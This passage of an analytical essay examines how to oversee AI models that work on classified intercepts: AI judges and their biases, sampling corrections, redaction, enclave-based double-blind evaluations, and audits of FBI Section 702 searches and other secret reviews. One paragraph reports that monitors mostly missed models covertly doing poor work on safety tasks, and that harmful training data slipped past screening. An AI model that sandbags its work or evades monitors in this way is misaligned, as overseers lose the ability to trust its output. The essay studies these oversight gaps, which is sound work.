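If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50 percent, so 80 percent agreement gives a κ of 0.6. At best, the AI judges mostly reached a κ between 0.2 and 0.4, which would correspond to 60 to 70 percent agreement. Showing the models some of the expert's explanations helped on one of the two questions. The scores were statistically unreliable because there were only 30 documents, and the models' verdicts on the same document varied while the expert's were stable. The judges included versions of Gemma, Llama and Mixtral that are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

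*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results. Models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and in the practical part they often relied on case law that didn't fit the facts. The examining committee concluded that legal judgement should stay with people, but it knew it was marking AI answers, which may have made it harsher.

Better models should make fewer reasoning mistakes, but a model can't work out by reasoning that the smugglers use their word for "probably" to mean "no" if that meaning appears only in secret files. The agency can put a glossary in the judge's instructions, but if the analysts who wrote it learned the wrong meaning, the judge will apply their mistake to all 33,000 comparisons.

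AI judges also have biases. The dental study notes that they recognise and favour their own text, and that later work linked this preference to how familiar the text seems. A summariser and a judge built on the same company's model might therefore favour the same smooth phrasing. The Pentagon has approved AI from eight companies for classified networks, so it could at least use a different supplier's model as the judge. The study cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human raters better than one large judge.

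The analysts can correct a biased judge, on average, by checking a random sample of its work. An estimate of the share of faithful summaries is

judge's pass rate on all summaries + (analysts' pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 94 percent of 10,000 summaries. The analysts check 200 of them and pass 170, whereas the judge passed 188. The analysts' pass rate on those 200 is 9 points lower than the judge's, so subtracting 9 points from 94 gives an estimate that about 85 percent of all the summaries are faithful.

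How much time this saves depends on how often the judge and the analysts disagree about individual summaries. If they disagree on 22 of the 200, the margin of error is about 4.4 points. The analysts' 200 verdicts alone would give 4.9, so the judge barely improves the estimate. If they disagree on only four, all of which the judge wrongly passed, the margin falls to about 1.9 points, and the analysts would have to check some 1,300 summaries to get the same margin without the judge. An AI judge saves a lot of cleared time only if it is very accurate, and cleared people have to establish that first.

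Sampling is also necessary because automated screening can miss problems that a capable model causes. Anthropic researchers found in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass automated safety screening. In November, OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed covert poor work on safety tasks. Both companies had large technical staffs who could investigate, but a small compartment might have nobody free to do so.

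### Downgrading and redaction

Officials can loosen the restrictions on the real intercepts instead of imitating them. Lowering a file from Top Secret to Secret opens it to more people, but moving the intercepts out of their compartment would widen access more.

Redacting the names, goods and day from the call about the shipment still leaves a man saying that something might go on a certain day if a permit comes through. An uncleared linguist could see that a summary had dropped the "if", but not that a blacked-out "cousin" was really a boat. Redaction is therefore promising for checking conditions and hedges, but nearly useless for checking code words. No known public experiment has compared ratings of redacted documents with ratings of the full ones.

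Redacting by hand takes time from staff who are already scarce, and the Pentagon has begun testing whether AI can help with classification decisions. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of Air Force AI tools, to take place within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the pilot succeeds, ACME would become the single authoritative reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Hundreds of designated officials now make those decisions. In a notice, the Air Force blamed their outdated tools for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and put the department's backlog at about 140 million paper pages.

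ACME is mainly meant to speed up data sharing between military commands, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. More help with labelling would be a by-product. The technology may also be less mature than Feinberg's memo suggests. The memo describes tools the Air Force had created, but on 28 August the service was still asking companies whether they had suitable technology, and it gave them a week to answer. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the rollout on 24 November. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use, and there are no known public error rates for ACME.

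Even a low error rate could release many secrets. If a tenth of the backlog must stay secret and the software wrongly releases one in a thousand of those pages, 14,000 secret pages would get out. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that much information is not sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter, but that AI could make the serious mistakes faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together secrets from many individually harmless releases.

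Clearer classification rules would help both people and software. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, wants to use language models to rework the classification guides, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*. With or without clearer guides, an AI that makes classification decisions on secret documents needs cleared people to label its training examples and check its answers, so ACME could well take more of their time at first than it saves.

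### Secure computing

The last substitute keeps the data as secret as before but changes who can run tests on them. It depends on an enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts whatever it processes, so even the computer's owner cannot read it.

The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which lets the chip sign messages in a way nobody else can forge. When a program loads, the chip computes and signs a short fingerprint of it. The model's owner and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on, then send the model and the test questions through encrypted channels. The program runs in the chip's secure enclave and releases only the agreed result, and the enclave then shuts down.

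Each side may also want to hide part of its own code. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) allows this if the software can show that the hidden code uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

Reaching agreement takes most of the time. The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2 took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, and the transfer and computing took just over one minute of that. The enclave slows the computing by less than 5 percent.

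In 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

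This is good evidence that two organisations will trust the method with material they care about, but the guarantees were incomplete. Outsiders could not inspect the proprietary code, and the system relied on a Google service to verify the chip's signed report, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing. Flash Lite is also a small model that ran on a single graphics chip, and the largest models would need a cluster. The technical report describes how the tests ran but gives no safety scores.

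*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) considers the approach particularly important for sensitive tests, such as those run by government bodies. But encryption does not lift the ban on putting classified data into unaccredited systems, so the enclave would have to be inside a classified data centre.

A developer's uncleared safety researchers cannot examine a model tuned on intercepts, but they could send a test into the enclave and get back a score. The model's answers might contain secrets, so cleared people would have to judge them. AVERI's staff did the equivalent in the Gemini trial by decrypting and evaluating the answers. An AI judge inside the enclave could replace the cleared judges only to the extent that it had proved accurate.

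Scores can also leak a little information. A score from 0 to 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, slightly more than one typed character. A malicious tester who designed the questions to extract an intercept could get up to about 1,250 characters from a thousand scores, enough for a paragraph of it. The agency would need to limit the number of tests and have someone review each program before it ran.

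NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet the needs of both AI developers and data owners. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* identifies the partner within NIST as CAISI, which already has agreements that support testing in classified settings. There is no known public statement that anyone has used an enclave this way on classified data.

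For the intercept summariser, the five substitutes would divide the work roughly like this:

| Substitute | What it takes off the cleared pool | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified stand-ins | Early training, and labels for ordinary speech | Code words and other cases with no public equivalent, and a test of whether judgements carry over |
| Synthetic calls | Supplying practice material for outside labellers and red-teamers | Checking for leaks and realism, and approving release |
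| AI feedback | Most routine comparisons, once the judge has proved accurate | Principles, secret context and a random sample of checks |
| Downgrading or redaction | Judgements that don't need the removed details | Deciding what to remove, and every judgement that depends on it |
| Secure computing | Designing outside tests | Reviewing the test programs, and judging any answers that may contain secrets |

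## Audits and histories of oversight done in secret

Whatever substitutes an agency uses, cleared people must still review the answers that nobody else may see. Such review is much older than language models, and three American cases have public results: FBI searches of intercepted messages, the design of nuclear warheads, and polygraph screening. Only the FBI case includes error rates from before and after reforms.

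### FBI searches of intercepted messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The collection also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff may search the FBI's share of it for an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts that make finding it likely, and be narrow enough to avoid retrieving much else.

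Everyone who directly checks the searches works inside the secret system. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit the searches and report violations to Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The FBI also has an internal audit office. The fullest public account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

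For several years after Congress passed the law in 2008, the Division's audits found no significant problems, but from about 2016 they found a growing number of improper searches. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practice broke both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The problems continued, and the violations the department reported in 2020 and 2021 included searches for people arrested during protests, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

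The FBI's search tools and rules explain much more of this than secrecy does. Its systems included the intercepts in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched them without realising. A batch tool let one person run thousands of searches on a single justification, so one bad decision could cause thousands of violations. The FBI also did not require staff to write down their reasons, although the CIA and the NSA did.

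The FBI and the Division also disagreed about what the rule meant. A senior Division official blamed "a fundamental misunderstanding of the standard" at the FBI, according to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ*, a privacy group's article about an earlier inspector general's report. Because FBI colleagues shared this bias, they could have agreed with each other about a search that the Division's lawyers considered illegal. The people who caught the mistake also had clearances, but worked for a different organisation and had learned the rule separately.

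Reforms followed from 2019 onwards. In 2021 the FBI took the intercepts out of default searches, required a lawyer's approval for large batches, and made staff explain each search for an American in their own words. A 2024 law added prior approval for nearly every such search, and an audit of each one within 180 days. Compliance rose:

| Searches from | Auditor | Searches checked | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
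| April 2020 to March 2021 | FBI audit office | 2,159 | 82% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | FBI audit office | 558 | 96% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | National Security Division | 9,089 | 98.6% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two are samples that include searches of other wiretap data and some searches for foreigners, and they measure only whether searches met the legal standard. The last row covers every search that the FBI labelled as a search for an American, and it also counts breaches of procedure. Of its 127 violations, 68 were searches that did not meet the legal standard. Typing errors caused 37 of those, and in 18 the user lacked enough facts to justify the search. An official factsheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), later put compliance at 98.9 percent.

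A high compliance rate can still leave many violations. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), by the civil liberties group CDT, estimated that FBI staff ran more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022, after the main reforms. The total number of searches fell much further after 2022. The FBI ran nearly three million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021 and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a favourable summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a continued fall from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. But the 2025 figure was 35 percent higher than the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

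Some officials feared the fall in searches had gone too far. They told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues were avoiding proper searches because of the paperwork, the repeated audits and the risk of losing access, which some called "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody had studied the cause of the fall. Auditors examine only the searches that staff run, so the error rate they report can't include threats missed because nobody searched.

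### The searches that left no record

In August 2024 the Division's lawyers learned about a filter in the FBI's main search system that let users narrow their results to the messages of one participant, who might be an American. The lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was a new search and needed its own approval and written reason. The system had not recorded these searches, so no audit of its logs could have found them. The lawyers have no access to the system, although they sometimes watch FBI staff use it.

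The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that criticises the programme, argues that the true number of searches for 2024 is therefore unknown and that the improvement in compliance "cannot be taken at face value". The Division thought most of the filtered searches would have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a search that staff had already justified. Both points can be true. For example, if staff had used the filter 5,000 times to find Americans' messages, always without the required approval, adding those searches to the 127 known violations would lower overall compliance from 98.6 percent to 64 percent, even if nearly all of them had a good reason.

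The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with proper records. The problem apparently affected more than one tool. In a March 2026 ruling that is still secret, the surveillance court told agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools", according to The American Prospect (2026). The article cites a New York Times report based on unclassified talking points.

An agency could make the same mistake with the intercept summariser. If the software lets an analyst shorten or regenerate a summary without recording the new version, reviewers could check every logged summary and still miss the one the analyst relied on.

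### Rival teams at the weapons laboratories

During the Cold War, teams at the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories competed to design nuclear warheads. Everyone involved had a clearance, but each team had a strong reason to find faults in the other's work. A test explosion then showed whether the winning design performed as its designers had predicted.

The end of US nuclear testing in 1992 made the weapons laboratories depend much more on expert review, both within each laboratory and between them, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The study was broadly positive about that review. Its main concern, according to Tabirian's trade newsletter article *Committee* (2016), was that design competition no longer gave staff enough practice to maintain their skills. The study recommended that the laboratories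 design and build a prototype warhead that would never enter the stockpile, so that staff could use the full range of their skills.

This warning came 23 years after the last test. The problem arose because designers had had too few new warheads to design, not because of secrecy. The case is the best evidence that cleared people can check each other well, though it is weaker than the FBI figures because it rests on a committee's judgement. The public cannot see which faults the rival teams caught.

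An agency could copy the arrangement by having two cleared teams build separate summarisers and attack each other's. But the laboratories had thousands of staff, and splitting six analysts would leave only three on each team. The teams would also need a substitute for the explosion, such as old calls with known outcomes. Without one, they could approve each other's mistakes.

### The polygraph

The polygraph records signs such as breathing and sweating while a person answers questions. US agencies have used it to screen staff since the 1940s, so it has helped determine who joins the pool of cleared staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the research by a committee of outside scientists for the Energy Department, called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". Committee staff selected 102 studies for close examination, but the adequate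 ones differed too much for the committee to pool their results.

In the committee's best-known illustration, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, or 200 for every spy caught. The same arithmetic makes false alarms so important for the nuclear classifier.

The finding came late, after agencies had been screening people this way for half a century. Congress's own technology advisers had questioned the evidence in 1983. Secrecy only partly explains the delay, because much of the weak research was public. The lack of feedback was a bigger problem. An agency seldom learns that someone who passed was a spy, and an innocent person who fails cannot prove their innocence, so examiners can work for decades without learning how often they are wrong. Analysts who grade summaries of calls that nobody checks again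 are in a similar position.

The committee did object to how the research was organised. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening*, it wanted an impartial body with no responsibility for detecting deception to run a considerable part of the research, under normal rules of scientific openness as far as security allowed. For the summariser, this would mean that the office running the programme should not also run the only test of whether it works.

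Even an open and highly critical review changed practice slowly. Six years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed more research and an end to screening among the options for Congress.

### Who could check classified AI now

Inspectors general are probably best placed to audit this oversight, because they work inside departments, hold clearances and can report to Congress. But President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, so their independence is less secure than it was. The FBI review also shows how limited their work can be in the time they are given. The inspector general's staff interviewed 26 people and read many documents, but they relied on the Division's judgments of individual searches. The FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, declined a voluntary interview, and the staff chose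 not to compel one because he had held the post for only the last weeks of the period under review.

They also recommended that the FBI keep a record of every request for its most sensitive searches, including those the deputy director refuses. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. But without a record of refusals, an auditor cannot tell whether the approval step ever prevents a search.

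Audit offices can be thinly staffed, as the FBI's was. During the review, its national security unit had three employees, three contract auditors and more than a dozen vacant posts. The office had put forward candidates, but a hiring freeze began in January 2025 while they awaited background checks. Two months later staff learned that the office would lose its separate status, and its head resigned in April. The contract that supplies the three auditors was due to end in 2026. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found the staff diligent and competent, but Division lawyers said the staff did not yet know the subject well enough to take sole responsibility for finding violations.

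The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, should have five members and needs three for a quorum. In April 2026 it had one, because President Trump had removed the others the year before. Its staff issued a report on Section 702 anyway, under a "Sub-Quorum Policy", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff concluded that recent reforms had improved compliance. That conclusion may well be right, since it matches the audits, but a board without a quorum cannot provide the second opinion that five members from different parties were meant to give. The board's remit is also narrow, so it could examine whether the summariser invades Americans' privacy, but probably not whether it overstates certainty by changing "might" to "will".

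Congressional committees have more power than any auditor, because Congress controls budgets and can let a law expire. Congress ordered the inspector general's review when it renewed Section 702 in 2024. The law expired on 12 June 2026, but collection may continue for up to a year under the court's March approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

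The committees do not control what stays secret. In April the two senior members of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the March ruling within 15 days, but it did not. According to VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), which retells a WIRED report, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained in October that officials had also missed their own 180-day limit, which ran out on 13 September. The 2024 law lets members of Congress attend some of the surveillance court's proceedings, but disputes continue over the conditions the Justice Department sets, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

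The most relevant body for military AI is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. MIT Technology Review reported that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to about 45. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut did not end testing, but it left fewer people to challenge the results. Having fewer independent reviewers matters for language models because the Pentagon and cloud companies, which test each new version of Claude, also want to use it or sell access to it. No known public report from the office gives results for a language model on a classified network.

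### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues that secret agencies and opaque AI, the two black boxes of her title, each make the other harder to oversee. Outsiders cannot see what a security agency does, and the agency's own staff may not be able to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

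Secrecy and the opacity of AI models each remove the usual remedy for the other. A cleared inspector can ask officials at a secretive agency to explain a decision, but they may have no explanation if the decision came from a model. Thousands of outsiders can probe an opaque model and publish its faults, but only if it holds no secrets.

Deeks proposes that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of AI roughly as it regulates covert action, by requiring the president's approval and notice to congressional committees. She wants lawyers and other overseers to have more technical help and to take part while an agency is still designing a system. She also sees technology companies and allied governments as possible checks, because they may know about secret programmes and have their own reasons to object.

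Presidential approval would make a named person responsible for the decision to use a model, but would not show how well the model works. A committee notified about the summariser could still never learn that it drops one condition in ten, so the notice would need to include measured error rates. Companies are also a fragile check, given what happened to Anthropic when it insisted on limits.

The main reply to Deeks is that cleared overseers can be adversarial, expert and well informed, and the surveillance cases provide good evidence for this. When the Justice Department reported that over three months the FBI had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, the surveillance court said this "strains credulity". It also called the FBI's reading of the rules "unreasonably lenient". The court appoints outside lawyers to argue points the government might not raise, and one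 of them prompted new limits on disclosing Americans' identities when officials vet travellers. Intelligence analysts have also forecast accurately when researchers tested them.

The reply is convincing for database searches, because each one has a search term, a named user and a written reason, and a lawyer who knows the rule can usually judge it from those. To judge one of the summariser's answers, a reviewer has to go back to the call and understand the language. At five minutes each, checking as many summaries as the Division checked searches would take about 760 hours, and the reviewers would have to come from the same small pool that labelled the training data. Deeks's argument is strongest for the summariser's unnoticed errors. It is weaker for misuse, such as an analyst asking about an ex-wife, because the request itself reveals the misuse.

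### What never enters the count

All three cases are public because somebody decided to publish them, so they may not be typical of secret oversight. Suppose that a share f of secret programmes have failed oversight, that the public hears about a share a of the failures, and that it hears about a share b of the successes. The share of failures among the programmes that the public knows about is then

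f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

If oversight has really failed in 10 percent of programmes, what the public sees depends almost entirely on a and b:

| Failures made public | Successes made public | Failures among known programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 53% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 30% | 1% |

Some pressures make failures more visible in the surveillance record, and others make them less visible. The government must publish the surveillance court's significant opinions, many of which concern violations, so failures are more likely to be seen. By contrast, if rival weapons designers catch a dangerous flaw, both the flaw and its discovery stay secret.

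Officials can also withhold information about failures. A declassified NSA inspector general's report described searches that broke the rules, but the government blacked out the number, according to POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank seeking FBI records of surveillance violations, was told in June to expect the first 128 pages in mid-August, two months after the law was due to expire. In March 2026 officials released the factsheet with the 98.9 percent compliance rate, but not the court's ruling from the same month. EPIC sued to obtain the ruling on 24 November.

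Nobody outside can estimate a and b, so these cases cannot show that secret review fails more often than open review. An agency using classified AI could avoid part of the problem by committing in advance to publish one number on a fixed date, whatever the result, such as the error rate in a random sample of summaries. The annual count of FBI searches works roughly like this. It was incomplete in 2024 because of the filter, but the public knows from it that searches fell from three million to a few thousand.
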